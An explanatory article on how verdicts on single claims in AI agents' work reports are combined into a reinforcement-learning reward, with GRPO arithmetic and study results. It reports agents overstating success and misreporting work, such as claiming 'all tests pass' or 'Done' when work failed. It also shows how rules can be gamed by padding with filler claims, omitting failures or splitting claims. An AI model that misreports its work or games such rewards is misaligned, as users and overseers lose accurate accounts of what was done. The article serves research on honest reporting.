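# Combining verdicts on individual claims into one reward for accurate agent reports

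## What is being scored, and why must it become one number?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task. It runs commands, edits files, reads the results and decides what to do next. When it stops, it normally writes a final report for the user on what it did and what happened. Many users read little else, so a false report can do damage even when most of the work was sound.

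Developers shape agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Training for accurate reports therefore requires a grade for each report. One way to produce it is to split the report into single statements, check each one against the logs, and combine the results with a formula called the aggregation rule. Depending on how the rule treats false, doubtful and missing statements, an agent might raise its score by becoming more accurate, by writing almost nothing, by surrounding a falsehood with trivial true statements, or by leaving out what went wrong.

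### Claims and verdicts

A claim is one checkable statement in a report. "I edited the loader and all the tests pass" contains two. A language model usually splits the report into claims. A checker then looks for evidence on each claim in the record of the episode, which holds the agent's commands, their outputs and exit codes, and the final state of the files and services. The checker returns one of three verdicts: supported if the record establishes the claim, contradicted if the record is incompatible with it, and unverifiable if the record does neither.

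Some of this checking needs no judgement. For example, a program can test whether a tool call included certain arguments. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) runs these mechanical checks first, and a passed check verifies a claim only if the claim states exactly the fact tested. Claims that need interpretation go to a second checker, which accepts paraphrases but requires support for any added fact or causal explanation.

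It makes sense to require evidence that matches the claim exactly, because evidence for a similar claim is easy to find. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded on an older version of the code, but the new build had not started.

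Contradicted and unverifiable claims are harder to tell apart. A checking prompt in *EmbodiExp* (2026), a system for agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, uses nearly the same three labels and includes the warning "Missing support alone is not a contradiction." *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark of how agents report after a tool fails, gives an example of a claim the evidence does not justify: the test runner crashes, and the agent reports that the tests pass. Under the three labels, "the tests pass" is unverifiable here because nobody knows what a working runner would have shown, but "I ran the tests and they passed" is contradicted because no run finished.

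The verdict on a claim depends as much on what the developer logged as on what the agent wrote. In a worked example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), configuration files alone can't settle a claim about an agent's emails, because they don't record which emails were sent. Delivery and server logs contradict the same claim because they show that an email went out without permission.

### How often reports go wrong

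The best figures on ordinary use come from the same study by Yang and colleagues. They annotated 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, taking at most one report from each randomly sampled session. Of these, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Most of the unfaithful reports had more than one, with 62 containing one, 43 containing two and 57 containing three or more.

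In this count, "unfaithful" covers both claims that the records contradict and claims that go beyond what the records establish, some of which may be true. In one of the study's cases, an agent kept only the summary line from a code checker, with the number of files examined and a note that the tool had fixed nothing, and then told the user "All clean." The line shows that a check ran but not that it found no errors, and a later check did find a formatting error. The annotators left a claim unresolved when the evidence was unavailable, and unresolved claims do not count toward the 37.24%. The sample comes from developers on public repositories who opted into logging, so the figure may not carry over to company codebases.

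To find out what kind of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases. They started from 1,221 annotations of inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected it. That left 395 claims. For 56 of them the records could not establish the relevant state of the work, which is a reminder that unverifiable claims are common even among those somebody has already disputed. The other 339 fell into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

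| Category | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% |

In the largest category, 110 claims overstated how complete the work was, 71 promised behaviour under conditions the code did not handle, and 56 treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request the user cared about had not changed.

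The 69.3% covers only errors that users noticed and agents conceded. Users who retry a broken feature will notice a false "it works now" much faster than a wrong explanation of why it broke, so the share among all false claims could well be lower. Still, agents in these cases repeatedly did real work and then overstated the result, and other studies find the same pattern. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls it false success, a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found it often in file reviews that agents had left unfinished.

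### One episode and six reports

Aggregation rules are easiest to compare on a fixed case. For evaluations, Yang and colleagues similarly recommend scoring an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one against the same work records. The invented episode below uses six reports for the same purpose.

A user asks a coding agent to back up a service's settings, move the service to a new configuration format, and then run the test suite. The backup command exits with an error, but the agent carries on. It converts only two of the three configuration files, then runs the 48 tests, and two fail.

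The episode has three reportable items, which are facts that a complete report must mention. The two failing tests and the unconverted file are critical, because either problem could mean that the service does not work. The failed backup is minor, since version control still holds the old settings. Leaving a reportable item out of a report is called an omission.

In the table, S, C and U stand for the numbers of supported, contradicted and unverifiable claims, and T for the total.

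| Report | S | C | U | T | Failures named | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | all three | seven claims about the work, three about what failed |
| False success | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | none | nine true claims about the work, then "all tests pass" |
| Silent | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | none | six true claims, all about steps that worked |
| Terse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | "I ran the test suite" |
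| Padded | 29 | 1 | 0 | 30 | none | False success plus twenty filler claims |
| Vague | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | backup only | six true claims, four like "the service is now more robust" |

A filler claim is a supported claim that tells the reader nothing relevant to the task, such as the number of files in a directory. Padded and False success mislead the reader about the tests in the same way; the twenty extra claims in Padded change only the proportion of claims that are supported. Silent contains no false claims, but would still leave most readers believing that the migration had worked. The reports on which Yang and colleagues tested their automatic detector averaged just under six claims with a definite label (2,356 claims across 409 reports), so Silent is of ordinary length and Padded is very long.

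These counts depend on how the splitter divides a report into claims. If an agent converts only two of three configuration files but reports "I converted the three configuration files," the sentence is contradicted as a single claim. A splitter that makes one claim per file would instead produce two supported claims and one contradicted claim. Any rule that counts claims depends on this arbitrary choice, so a developer has to choose one splitting convention before comparing scores.

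### Why the verdicts must become one number

The table shows that Full is the best report, but a training algorithm can't use that observation directly. For each attempt, the algorithm computes the change to the model's parameters that would make the attempt's text more likely. It then multiplies that change by a number whose sign determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and whose size determines how far. The counts (9, 1, 0) for False success and (6, 0, 4) for Vague don't provide that number. To get it, someone has to choose an aggregation rule, which sets how many supported claims make up for a contradicted one.

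GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a widely used algorithm that shows plainly what then happens to the number. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The model produces a group of attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt receives a reward R. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread:

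advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts and writes the Full, Silent, False success and Vague reports, one per attempt. Each report is scored with the simplest precision-style rule, R = S/T, which measures how much of what the agent said is supported. The four scores have a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of about 0.164.

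| Attempt | Reward S/T | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | +0.125 | +0.76 |
| Silent | 1.00 | +0.125 | +0.76 |
| False success | 0.90 | +0.025 | +0.15 |
| Vague | 0.60 | −0.275 | −1.68 |

False success has a positive advantage only because Vague lowered the average, so the update makes its text more likely, including the words "all tests pass". If Terse, which scores 1.00, replaces Vague, the mean rises to 0.975 and False success has an advantage of −1.73. The update then makes the same report less likely, even though its reward hasn't changed. Over many groups, the effects of which reports happen to be grouped together average out, and the updates favor whatever scores above the agent's current average.

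Adding five points to every report's reward would leave each advantage unchanged, so only the differences between rewards affect training. These differences must be between reports that the agent writes. If all four attempts omit the failures, no rule can reinforce a report that mentions them. Full and Silent have equal advantages in the table, so this rule does not train an agent to move from Silent to Full.

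Dividing by the standard deviation turns small differences into strong training signals when the reports in a group score almost alike. In the group with Terse, the largest gap between two rewards was 0.1, but it produced an advantage of −1.73, larger in size than the one Vague received for a gap of 0.4. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division distorts training and drops it in a variant called Dr. GRPO, which keeps just the reward minus the mean.

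The same work found that standard GRPO has a length bias because it also divides each attempt's update by the attempt's token count. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token report receives −0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token report receives only −0.001. GRPO therefore penalizes bad outputs less per token when they are long and reinforces good ones more when they are short, whatever the aggregation rule. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO made incorrect answers substantially shorter. A developer who sees reports grow during training should rule out this bias before attributing the growth to the aggregation rule.

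The advantage applies to the whole output, so a reward for the task alone also affects the report. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model twenty times with a version of GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only success at the puzzle. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted anywhere from about 26% to 90% of their failures, with ten runs above the starting model's admission rate and ten below. When a group mixes solved and failed attempts, the failed ones have negative advantages, so an honest admission at the end of a failed attempt is penalized too. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, excluding the admission from this signal raised the admission rate by 0.19 on average, although larger follow-ups did not show that it reliably reduces the variation between runs.

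Credit can be assigned more finely. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies its reward only to the tokens that express claims. Both still give each token a single number, so someone has to decide how much each verdict counts relative to the others.

### Evidence from a neighbouring task

Most training experiments with claim-based rewards concern factual writing, in which a model answers a question at length from what it knows and a checker compares the claims with outside sources. A typical example is *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), whose reward, in the symbols used here, is S/(T+1) + λ·log(1+S), plus a bonus μ if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ. *Think Through Uncertainty* instead counts the correct claims and subtracts a small fixed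 penalty for every claim made. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which retrained models with published methods to see whether the gains hold up, scored long answers such as biographies.

A rule for combining verdicts uses the same arithmetic for biographies and agent reports. But a model writing a biography may be wrong because it does not know the facts, while an agent writing a report usually has the failed test in its context and can report it accurately by reading it there. Nobody can list everything a good biography should contain, whereas an episode can supply a short list of failures that the user needs to hear about. Accuracy may therefore be easier to train in reports than in biographies, and omissions may be easier to detect, but both are untested guesses.

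Some work on agents comes close to combining verdicts on a report's claims into one reward. *Loyal Agents* (2026) averages support scores over the reasons an agent gives for a decision and adds the average to a score for the decision, but those reasons are not an account of work done. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, checks an agent's report against logs that the agent cannot alter, but checks only certain lines in a fixed format and gives an all-or-nothing reward. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the model writes a second output about its own conduct, which is rewarded only for honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models under rewards for single verdicts such as "this program is correct", and found that two rewards with the same expected payoff at the start can produce an honest model in one case and a bluffing one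 in the other.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained agents under different aggregation rules and compared the resulting reports. Yang and colleagues list training on claim-level feedback as future work and leave open whether it would make reports more faithful without slowing the task. For now, predictions about how a rule would affect agent reports rest on arithmetic and on results carried over from factual writing.

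## When does each rule pay the agent to add one more claim?

Suppose a report already has T claims, S of them supported, and the agent could add one more. Let q be the probability that the checker marks the new claim supported. For each basic aggregation rule, simple algebra gives the threshold that q must exceed for the new claim to raise the expected reward. Training pushes the agent to include claims whose q is above the threshold and leave out those below it, because such reports score higher on average.

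| Rule | Reward | One more claim raises the expected reward when |
|---|---|---|
| Average | S/T | q > S/T |
| Smoothed average | S/(T+1) | q > S/(T+1) |
| Sum | S − c·C | q > c/(1+c) |
| Average plus detail bonus | S/T + λ·log(1+S) | q > (S/T) / [1 + λ(T+1)·log((S+2)/(S+1))] |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if S = T, otherwise 0 | never |

The penalty for a contradicted claim is c, the weight of the bonus is λ, and log is the natural logarithm. The derivations assume that the new claim is judged either supported or contradicted and that adding it does not change the other verdicts.

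Because checkers make mistakes, q can differ from the probability that the claim is true. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two people labelled 300 claims from factual answers. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A true claim that is hard to check can therefore have a low q. In an agent report, "the backup failed because the disk was full" is probably harder to check than "I ran the backup command", even if both are true.

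### The average

The average became a standard measure through work on biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each biography into short statements called atomic facts and checked them against Wikipedia. Stricter methods gave an answer zero if any part of it lacked support, so an answer with two thirds of its facts supported scored the same as one with a tenth. FActScore separates them by taking the share of supported facts in an answer y:

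f(y) = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[fact a is supported] = S/T

A is the list of facts in the answer, and the bracket equals 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the mean of f over the prompts it answers. The formula gives every fact equal weight.

If the agent adds a claim, the expected average becomes (S+q)/(T+1). Subtracting the old score gives the expected gain:

(S+q)/(T+1) − S/T = (q − S/T)/(T+1)

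The gain is positive only if q exceeds S/T, the share of claims already supported. For example, if nine claims each have a 99% chance of passing and a tenth, which explains why a test failed, has an 80% chance, the report's expected score is 0.971. Leaving out the explanation raises it to 0.99. The agent can keep raising its expected score by dropping the least certain remaining claim, until all the remaining claims are equally certain or only one is left.

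This rule does not penalize length itself. If every claim has a 95% chance of passing, a report has an expected score of 0.95 whether it contains one claim or fifty. The rule favors short reports when the agent is more certain of some claims than others, because an agent that writes one claim can choose its safest. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* makes the related point that a model can produce one correct fact much more easily than fifty without an error, yet both answers score 100%.

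Deleting weak material can raise the average substantially. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,000 answers to keep only the content that rested on reliable reasoning steps. The average factuality score rose from 67.79% to 79.80%. In 96% of cases the rewritten answer contained nothing beyond what the original answer and reasoning supported, so almost all of the gain came from removing or softening weak material. That may well improve a biography, but in an agent report the weak material could include the only explanation of what went wrong.

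Many of an agent's claims, such as test results it has just read, have a q close to 1. Adding such a claim to a report with no unsupported claims cannot raise the average and barely lowers its expected value. This is why the average gives Full and Silent the same score.

Min and colleagues noted that a model could score higher by abstaining or by giving fewer facts, and they recommended reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score. The definition in their paper has no penalty for brevity, but they later added one to the software. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates that without a penalty, an answer with a single correct fact scores 100%, higher than a long answer with 99% of its facts right.

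The release notes, which Safety CLI reproduces, compare the penalty to the one in BLEU, a score for machine translation. In the code that Min (2023) released, an answer with T facts keeps its ordinary score if T is greater than γ. Otherwise the program multiplies the score by

exp(1 − γ/T)

With γ at its default value of 10, the score for Silent, which has six supported claims, drops from 1.000 to 0.513, and the score for Terse drops to about 0.0001. Full has exactly ten claims, so it keeps its score of 1.000.

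This correction is far too strong for a training reward. Adding a claim that is certain to be false to Silent lowers its average from 1 to 6/7, but it also reduces the length penalty, so the score rises from 0.513 to 0.558. A false claim raises the score of every report with fewer than ten claims, provided at least one is supported. Even when a report has nine claims, all supported, adding a false tenth raises the score from 0.895 to 0.900. According to PyPI's *FActScore* page, the penalty usually leaves the ranking of systems unchanged, and ten facts amount to about two sentences. The penalty is therefore a reasonable safeguard for comparing biographies, but an agent trained on the score could learn to pad short reports with any claims, true or false.

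### The smoothed average

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* adds 1 to the denominator of the average to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. This also gives the agent a reason to write more. The added 1 lowers the score as much as one extra unsupported claim would, and its effect shrinks as the number of claims grows. A report with no errors scores 0.500 with one claim, 0.857 with six and 0.909 with ten.

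The expected gain from one more claim is

(S+q)/(T+2) − S/(T+1) = (q − S/(T+1))/(T+2)

so q has to exceed S/(T+1). For an error-free report of ten claims, the threshold is 0.909, whereas the plain average requires certainty just to break even. A safe claim always raises the score, whether or not the reader needs it.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* expresses the same effect by writing the score as P·T/(1+T), where P = S/T. If P stays fixed, the score rises with the number of claims, even when the explicit bonus for detail is zero. In the biographies the study examined, the mean reward, which included this term, also rose with the number of filler claims.

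Length can even make up for a falsehood. A report with T claims, one of them false, scores (T−1)/(T+1). This exceeds the 10/11 scored by Full, the complete and honest report, when T is above 21. False success has ten claims, so adding twelve filler claims is enough to raise its score above Full's.

### The sum

A sum gives one point for each supported claim and takes away c points for each contradicted one. The new claim therefore changes the expected reward by

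q·1 − (1−q)·c

which is positive when q > c/(1+c). If c is 1, the agent gains from any claim that is more likely than not to pass. The threshold is 0.8 for c = 4, 0.9 for c = 9 and 0.95 for c = 19. It does not depend on the rest of the report, so a developer can choose the level of certainty the agent should have and set c accordingly.

If c is zero, every claim with any chance of passing is worth making. Exams that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or a wrong one encourage guessing in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks grade language models this way, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise similar model that admits when it is unsure.

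When answers contain several claims, the same mistake makes them longer. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) credits answers for facts that it classes as consistent and penalizes them for the rest. Without the penalty, the method favoured longer answers and produced a similar number of claims to a variant that simply preferred the longest answer.

*Think Through Uncertainty* also uses a sum of this kind, with a fixed penalty of 0.6 for every claim. A correct claim therefore earns 0.4 and an incorrect one loses 0.6. The loss is 1.5 times the gain, so c = 1.5 and the threshold for q is 0.6.

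The threshold controls how certain a claim must be but not whether anyone needs it. The number of files in a directory is easy to get right, so reporting it clears any threshold short of certainty and adds as much reward as reporting that two tests failed. An agent that maximizes the sum should therefore list every trivial claim it can safely make. *Think Through Uncertainty* guards against this by replacing the sum with −1 when an answer fails a separate relevance check. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead scores a fixed list of required checks. An answer gets 1 for meeting a check, 0 for leaving the content out and a negative score for contradicting it. Because the benchmark fixes the checks in advance, an irrelevant true claim adds nothing to the score.

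### The detail bonus

A developer who wants fuller reports without giving a whole point for every claim can add λ·log(1+S) to the average. The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less. The first adds 0.693λ, the eleventh 0.087λ and the thirtieth 0.033λ.

The shrinking bonus does little to discourage padding, because the penalty for a doubtful claim shrinks too. In the average, the gain or loss from a new claim is divided by T+1. The bonus falls at nearly the same rate, so the balance between them hardly changes as a report without errors grows. For such a report, the threshold is close to 1/(1+λ) at any length beyond a few claims. At ten claims it is 0.990 for λ = 0.01 and 0.913 for λ = 0.1, the two weights that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* tested. A claim that is certain to be correct always raises the reward, however trivial it is.

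That work adds the bonus to the smoothed average, which lowers the thresholds further, to 0.900 and 0.823. The same reward includes a relevance bonus to counter irrelevant claims. The next section covers how trained models responded to these weights.

### All-or-nothing

The last rule gives a reward of 1 if the record supports every claim and 0 otherwise. Let P be the probability that all the existing claims pass, and q the probability that a new claim passes if they do. Adding the claim changes the expected reward from P to P·q. At best, when q = 1, the expected reward stays the same, so adding an optional claim never raises it. If claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of passing, the expected reward is 0.77 for five claims and 0.60 for ten.

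*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this rule for long answers, with separate penalties for bad formatting and low information density. The argument for such a strict rule is based on its effect on false claims rather than useful ones.

### The six reports scored

The table applies the rules to the six sample reports. An unverifiable claim counts in T but adds nothing to the sum.

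| Report | S/T | S/(T+1) | Sum, c = 1 | Sum, c = 20 | S/T + bonus, λ = 0.01 | S/T + bonus, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.000 | 0.909 | 10 | 10 | 1.024 | 1.240 |
| False success | 0.900 | 0.818 | 8 | −11 | 0.923 | 1.130 |
| Silent | 1.000 | 0.857 | 6 | 6 | 1.019 | 1.195 |
| Terse | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 | 1.007 | 1.069 |
| Padded | 0.967 | 0.935 | 28 | 9 | 1.001 | 1.307 |
| Vague | 0.600 | 0.545 | 6 | 6 | 0.619 | 0.795 |

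Full, Silent and Terse tie under both the plain average and the all-or-nothing rule. The all-or-nothing rule gives them 1 each and the other three reports 0. Neither rule ever ranks a report with a false claim above Full, but they also give the agent no reason to prefer Full to the report "I ran the test suite".

The smoothed average breaks the tie in Full's favour but ranks Padded first, with 0.935 against Full's 0.909. So a report that falsely says all the tests pass scores higher than the one that names every failure. If GRPO compares Full, Silent, False success and Padded under this rule, the advantages are +0.64, −0.50, −1.36 and +1.22. The update makes Padded's text more likely, including its false sentence about the tests, and weights it almost twice as heavily as Full's.

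Padded has nineteen more supported claims than Full and one contradicted claim, so under the sum Full wins only if c exceeds 19. Raising c to 20 puts Full ahead by one point, but two more filler claims would put Padded back in the lead. The agent can overcome any larger c the same way, by adding more filler. Raising c to 20 also raises the threshold to 0.952, so the agent now loses reward on average when it makes an honest claim that has a 95% chance of passing.

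The detail bonus works best here when it is small. With λ = 0.01 on the plain average, Full scores highest and Padded scores below even Terse. But Full leads Silent by only 0.005, and above λ ≈ 0.033 Padded overtakes Full. If the developer adds the bonus to the smoothed average instead, Padded scores highest at either weight.

An agent that writes Padded would still score higher under every rule in the table if it replaced "all tests pass" with "two tests fail". Under the averages, though, the improvement shrinks as the report gets longer. Correcting the claim adds 0.100 to the plain average of False success but only 0.033 to that of Padded. Under the sum, it adds 1 + c in both. Padding therefore reduces the penalty for a false claim under an average, while under a sum it leaves the penalty unchanged but adds reward that offsets it.

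### What happens when one fact becomes three claims

If the splitter divides only one of False success's ten claims into three, the effect on the reward depends on which claim it divides and the verdicts the three parts receive.

| Change to False success | S | C | S/T | S/(T+1) | Sum, c = 1 | S/T + bonus, λ = 0.01 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 8 | 0.923 | 0 |
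| A true claim becomes three true ones | 11 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.846 | 10 | 0.942 | 0 |
| The false claim becomes three false ones | 9 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.692 | 6 | 0.773 | 0 |
| The false claim becomes two true and one false | 11 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.846 | 10 | 0.942 | 0 |

The last row, which follows the pattern of the three configuration files, matters most for agents. If the splitter turns "all tests pass" into a claim for each of the 48 tests, one contradicted claim becomes 46 supported claims and two contradicted ones. The reward for False success then rises from 0.900 to 0.965 on the plain average and from 8 to 53 on the sum with c = 1. Only the all-or-nothing rule is unaffected, because a false statement still has at least one false part however finely the splitter divides it.

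Full's plain average also stays at 1.000 when a true claim becomes three, but its smoothed average rises from 0.909 to 0.923 and its sum from 10 to 12. An agent could get these gains just by writing sentences that split into many pieces. In the example prompts for the splitter in *FActScore*, a sentence about a music producer is split into separate facts that include both "He has worked with Willie Nelson" and "Willie Nelson is an artist." Similarly, an agent that names the tools it used might get a point for the fact that one of them is a test runner.

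Splitters are also inconsistent. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored the same responses twice, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Suppose four attempts at a task report the same true facts, but the splitter finds nine, ten, eleven and twelve claims in them. The plain average gives all four the same score, so GRPO favors none of them. The sum and the smoothed average give higher scores to the attempts with more claims, so GRPO reinforces the wording that happened to yield the most.

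## Do trained models become terse or padded?

An agent can raise its average score per claim by deleting its least certain claims or by adding safe ones, so we can't tell from the algebra alone whether training will make its reports shorter or longer. Experiments with factual answers have produced both results. In one comparison, the same reward made one model's answers longer and cut the number of claims in another model's answers by more than half.

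### What each term of the reward did

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports the most detailed measurements. Its reward is the smoothed average plus the detail bonus, weighted by λ, and the relevance bonus μ, which an answer earns if it beats the original model's answer.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 7,000 synthetic questions. The model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, and the researchers trained it to imitate the most precise answer to each. They used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO, in groups of four answers. They evaluated the result on six sets of questions with VeriScore, a program that extracts claims and checks them against web searches. GPT-4o also compared each answer with the original model's. A win rate below 50% means GPT-4o usually preferred the original.

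| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | All claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.6 | 50.0 |
| Smoothed average | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 40.1 | 43.5 |
| Average and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 48.8 | 36.9 |
| Average and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 39.8 | 54.4 |
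| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 61.2 | 45.7 |

Training with the smoothed average made answers more factual but worse in GPT-4o's judgment. Precision rose by almost 25 points, and answers contained more supported claims and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. Adding the detail bonus further increased precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. When the researchers read the answers, they found that true but general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both precision and the supported count. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had no details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

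The relevance bonus undid most of this damage with little loss of precision or detail. Compared with the smoothed average alone, it raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by 1.6 points, with one fewer supported claim per answer. Adding a small detail bonus produced about four more supported claims per answer and kept the win rate above 50%. With a detail bonus ten times larger (λ = 0.1), the model wrote 88% more supported claims than the original, but unsupported claims also rose and the win rate fell to 45.7%. The relevance bonus evidently could not offset a detail bonus that large. The researchers set λ to zero for their main model.

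The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so small differences between its rows may be chance. The fall to 36.9% is probably too large to be chance, and it fits what the researchers saw in the answers.

### Why the average alone did not shorten answers

The same researchers warn that rewarding factuality alone teaches a model to write "much shorter and less detailed responses". The second row of the table seems to contradict this.

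Reinforcement learning started from a model already trained to imitate its own most precise answers. That first stage shortened the answers, raising precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cutting supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, which implies roughly 30 claims in all. Reinforcement learning then added about ten more claims. The warning about terseness therefore holds for the first stage, but the increase in the second needs another explanation.

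Smoothing favours longer answers, but the effect is tiny at this length. At 70% precision, going from 30 claims to 40 raises the score from 0.677 to 0.683, about the same gain as raising precision by 0.6 percentage points. Dr. GRPO doesn't magnify this difference, because it doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards. Smoothing also does little to stop answers from shrinking. One certain claim scores 0.5 and two score 0.667, but three score 0.75, more than the 0.677 for 30 claims at 70% precision.

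Dilution is a better explanation. A new claim raises the smoothed average if its chance of being supported exceeds roughly the share of claims already supported. That share was only a little over half when reinforcement learning began, so almost any safe general fact qualifies. For an answer with 21 of 30 claims supported, one more claim that is certain to be supported adds 0.0101 to the smoothed average, which is meant to measure accuracy, and only 0.0004 to the detail bonus at λ = 0.01. The accuracy term therefore rewards filler over twenty times as much as the detail bonus does.

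Dilution would explain why precision and claim counts rose together while the win rate fell. It would also explain why the relevance bonus worked, because for the same answer, winning the comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, about as much as fourteen filler claims that are certain to be supported. Dilution doesn't explain how a bonus as small as λ = 0.01 raised the supported count from 30.0 to 38.3, though some of that increase may be noise.

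If this explanation is right, models trained with a precision-style reward pad most where they are often wrong, because adding correct claims to an answer with no errors doesn't raise its score.

### The same idea on other models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small models with GRPO, varying only the reward. The first reward was 1 if no sentence lacked support and 0 otherwise. A second added the detail and relevance bonuses from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, each with a weight of 0.1. Another scored only how many points on a checklist for the question the answer covered. They counted each factual sentence as one claim.

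| Reward | Qwen3-4B: claims | Qwen3-4B: answers fully supported | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: claims | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.0 | 21.4% | 19.4 | 20.6% |
| Support only | 11.7 | 41.2% | 8.6 | 51.2% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 19.9 | 30.8% | 8.9 | 49.6% |
| Checklist only | 36.0 | 9.7% | 34.5 | 14.9% |

Both models became terse when the reward depended only on whether their claims were supported. This is consistent with the all-or-nothing rule, under which adding supported claims can't make up for an unsupported one. In early runs on the DeepSeek model, answers shortened sharply within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

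The two bonuses then made Qwen's answers longer than they were originally but barely lengthened DeepSeek's. Going from nine supported claims to nineteen earns 0.1 · log(20/10), or about 0.07. The ten extra claims are therefore worth adding only if they lower the chance of a fully supported answer by less than seven percentage points. A model that often makes errors would lose more than it gained. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that such a reward overwrites the DeepSeek model's style of long answer more easily, but they leave the question open.

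When other researchers used the continuous reward, the results also depended on the model. Luo and colleagues trained four models with a version of it as a baseline for their own method, and scored them on a measure that combines precision with the number of correct claims. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* had used, improved most, from 61.5 to 68.0. Qwen3-14B rose from 67.5 to 69.2, but the two smaller Qwen models each lost about half a point or slightly more.

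### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported the first independent attempt to reproduce five factuality methods, including this one, which it calls FactGRPO, and none reproduced in full. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on biographies, general fact-seeking instructions and two sets of short questions. No method substantially improved on the untrained model.

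Some trained models made fewer claims per biography than the untrained model, and one made more. The untrained model averaged 27.6 claims, of which 12.0 were supported, and FactGRPO averaged 25.4, of which 10.1 were supported. KnowRL, whose reward suits short questions with a known answer, averaged 29.8 claims but had fewer supported claims than the untrained model. FAITH, which was also trained on short answers, averaged 0.6 claims, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. It still had the highest precision of any model on the biographies, at 37.4%, so ranking the models on precision alone would put it first.

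The study's examples show why FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 under the smoothed average. If the model had stopped after admitting ignorance, it would have made no claims and scored 0. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

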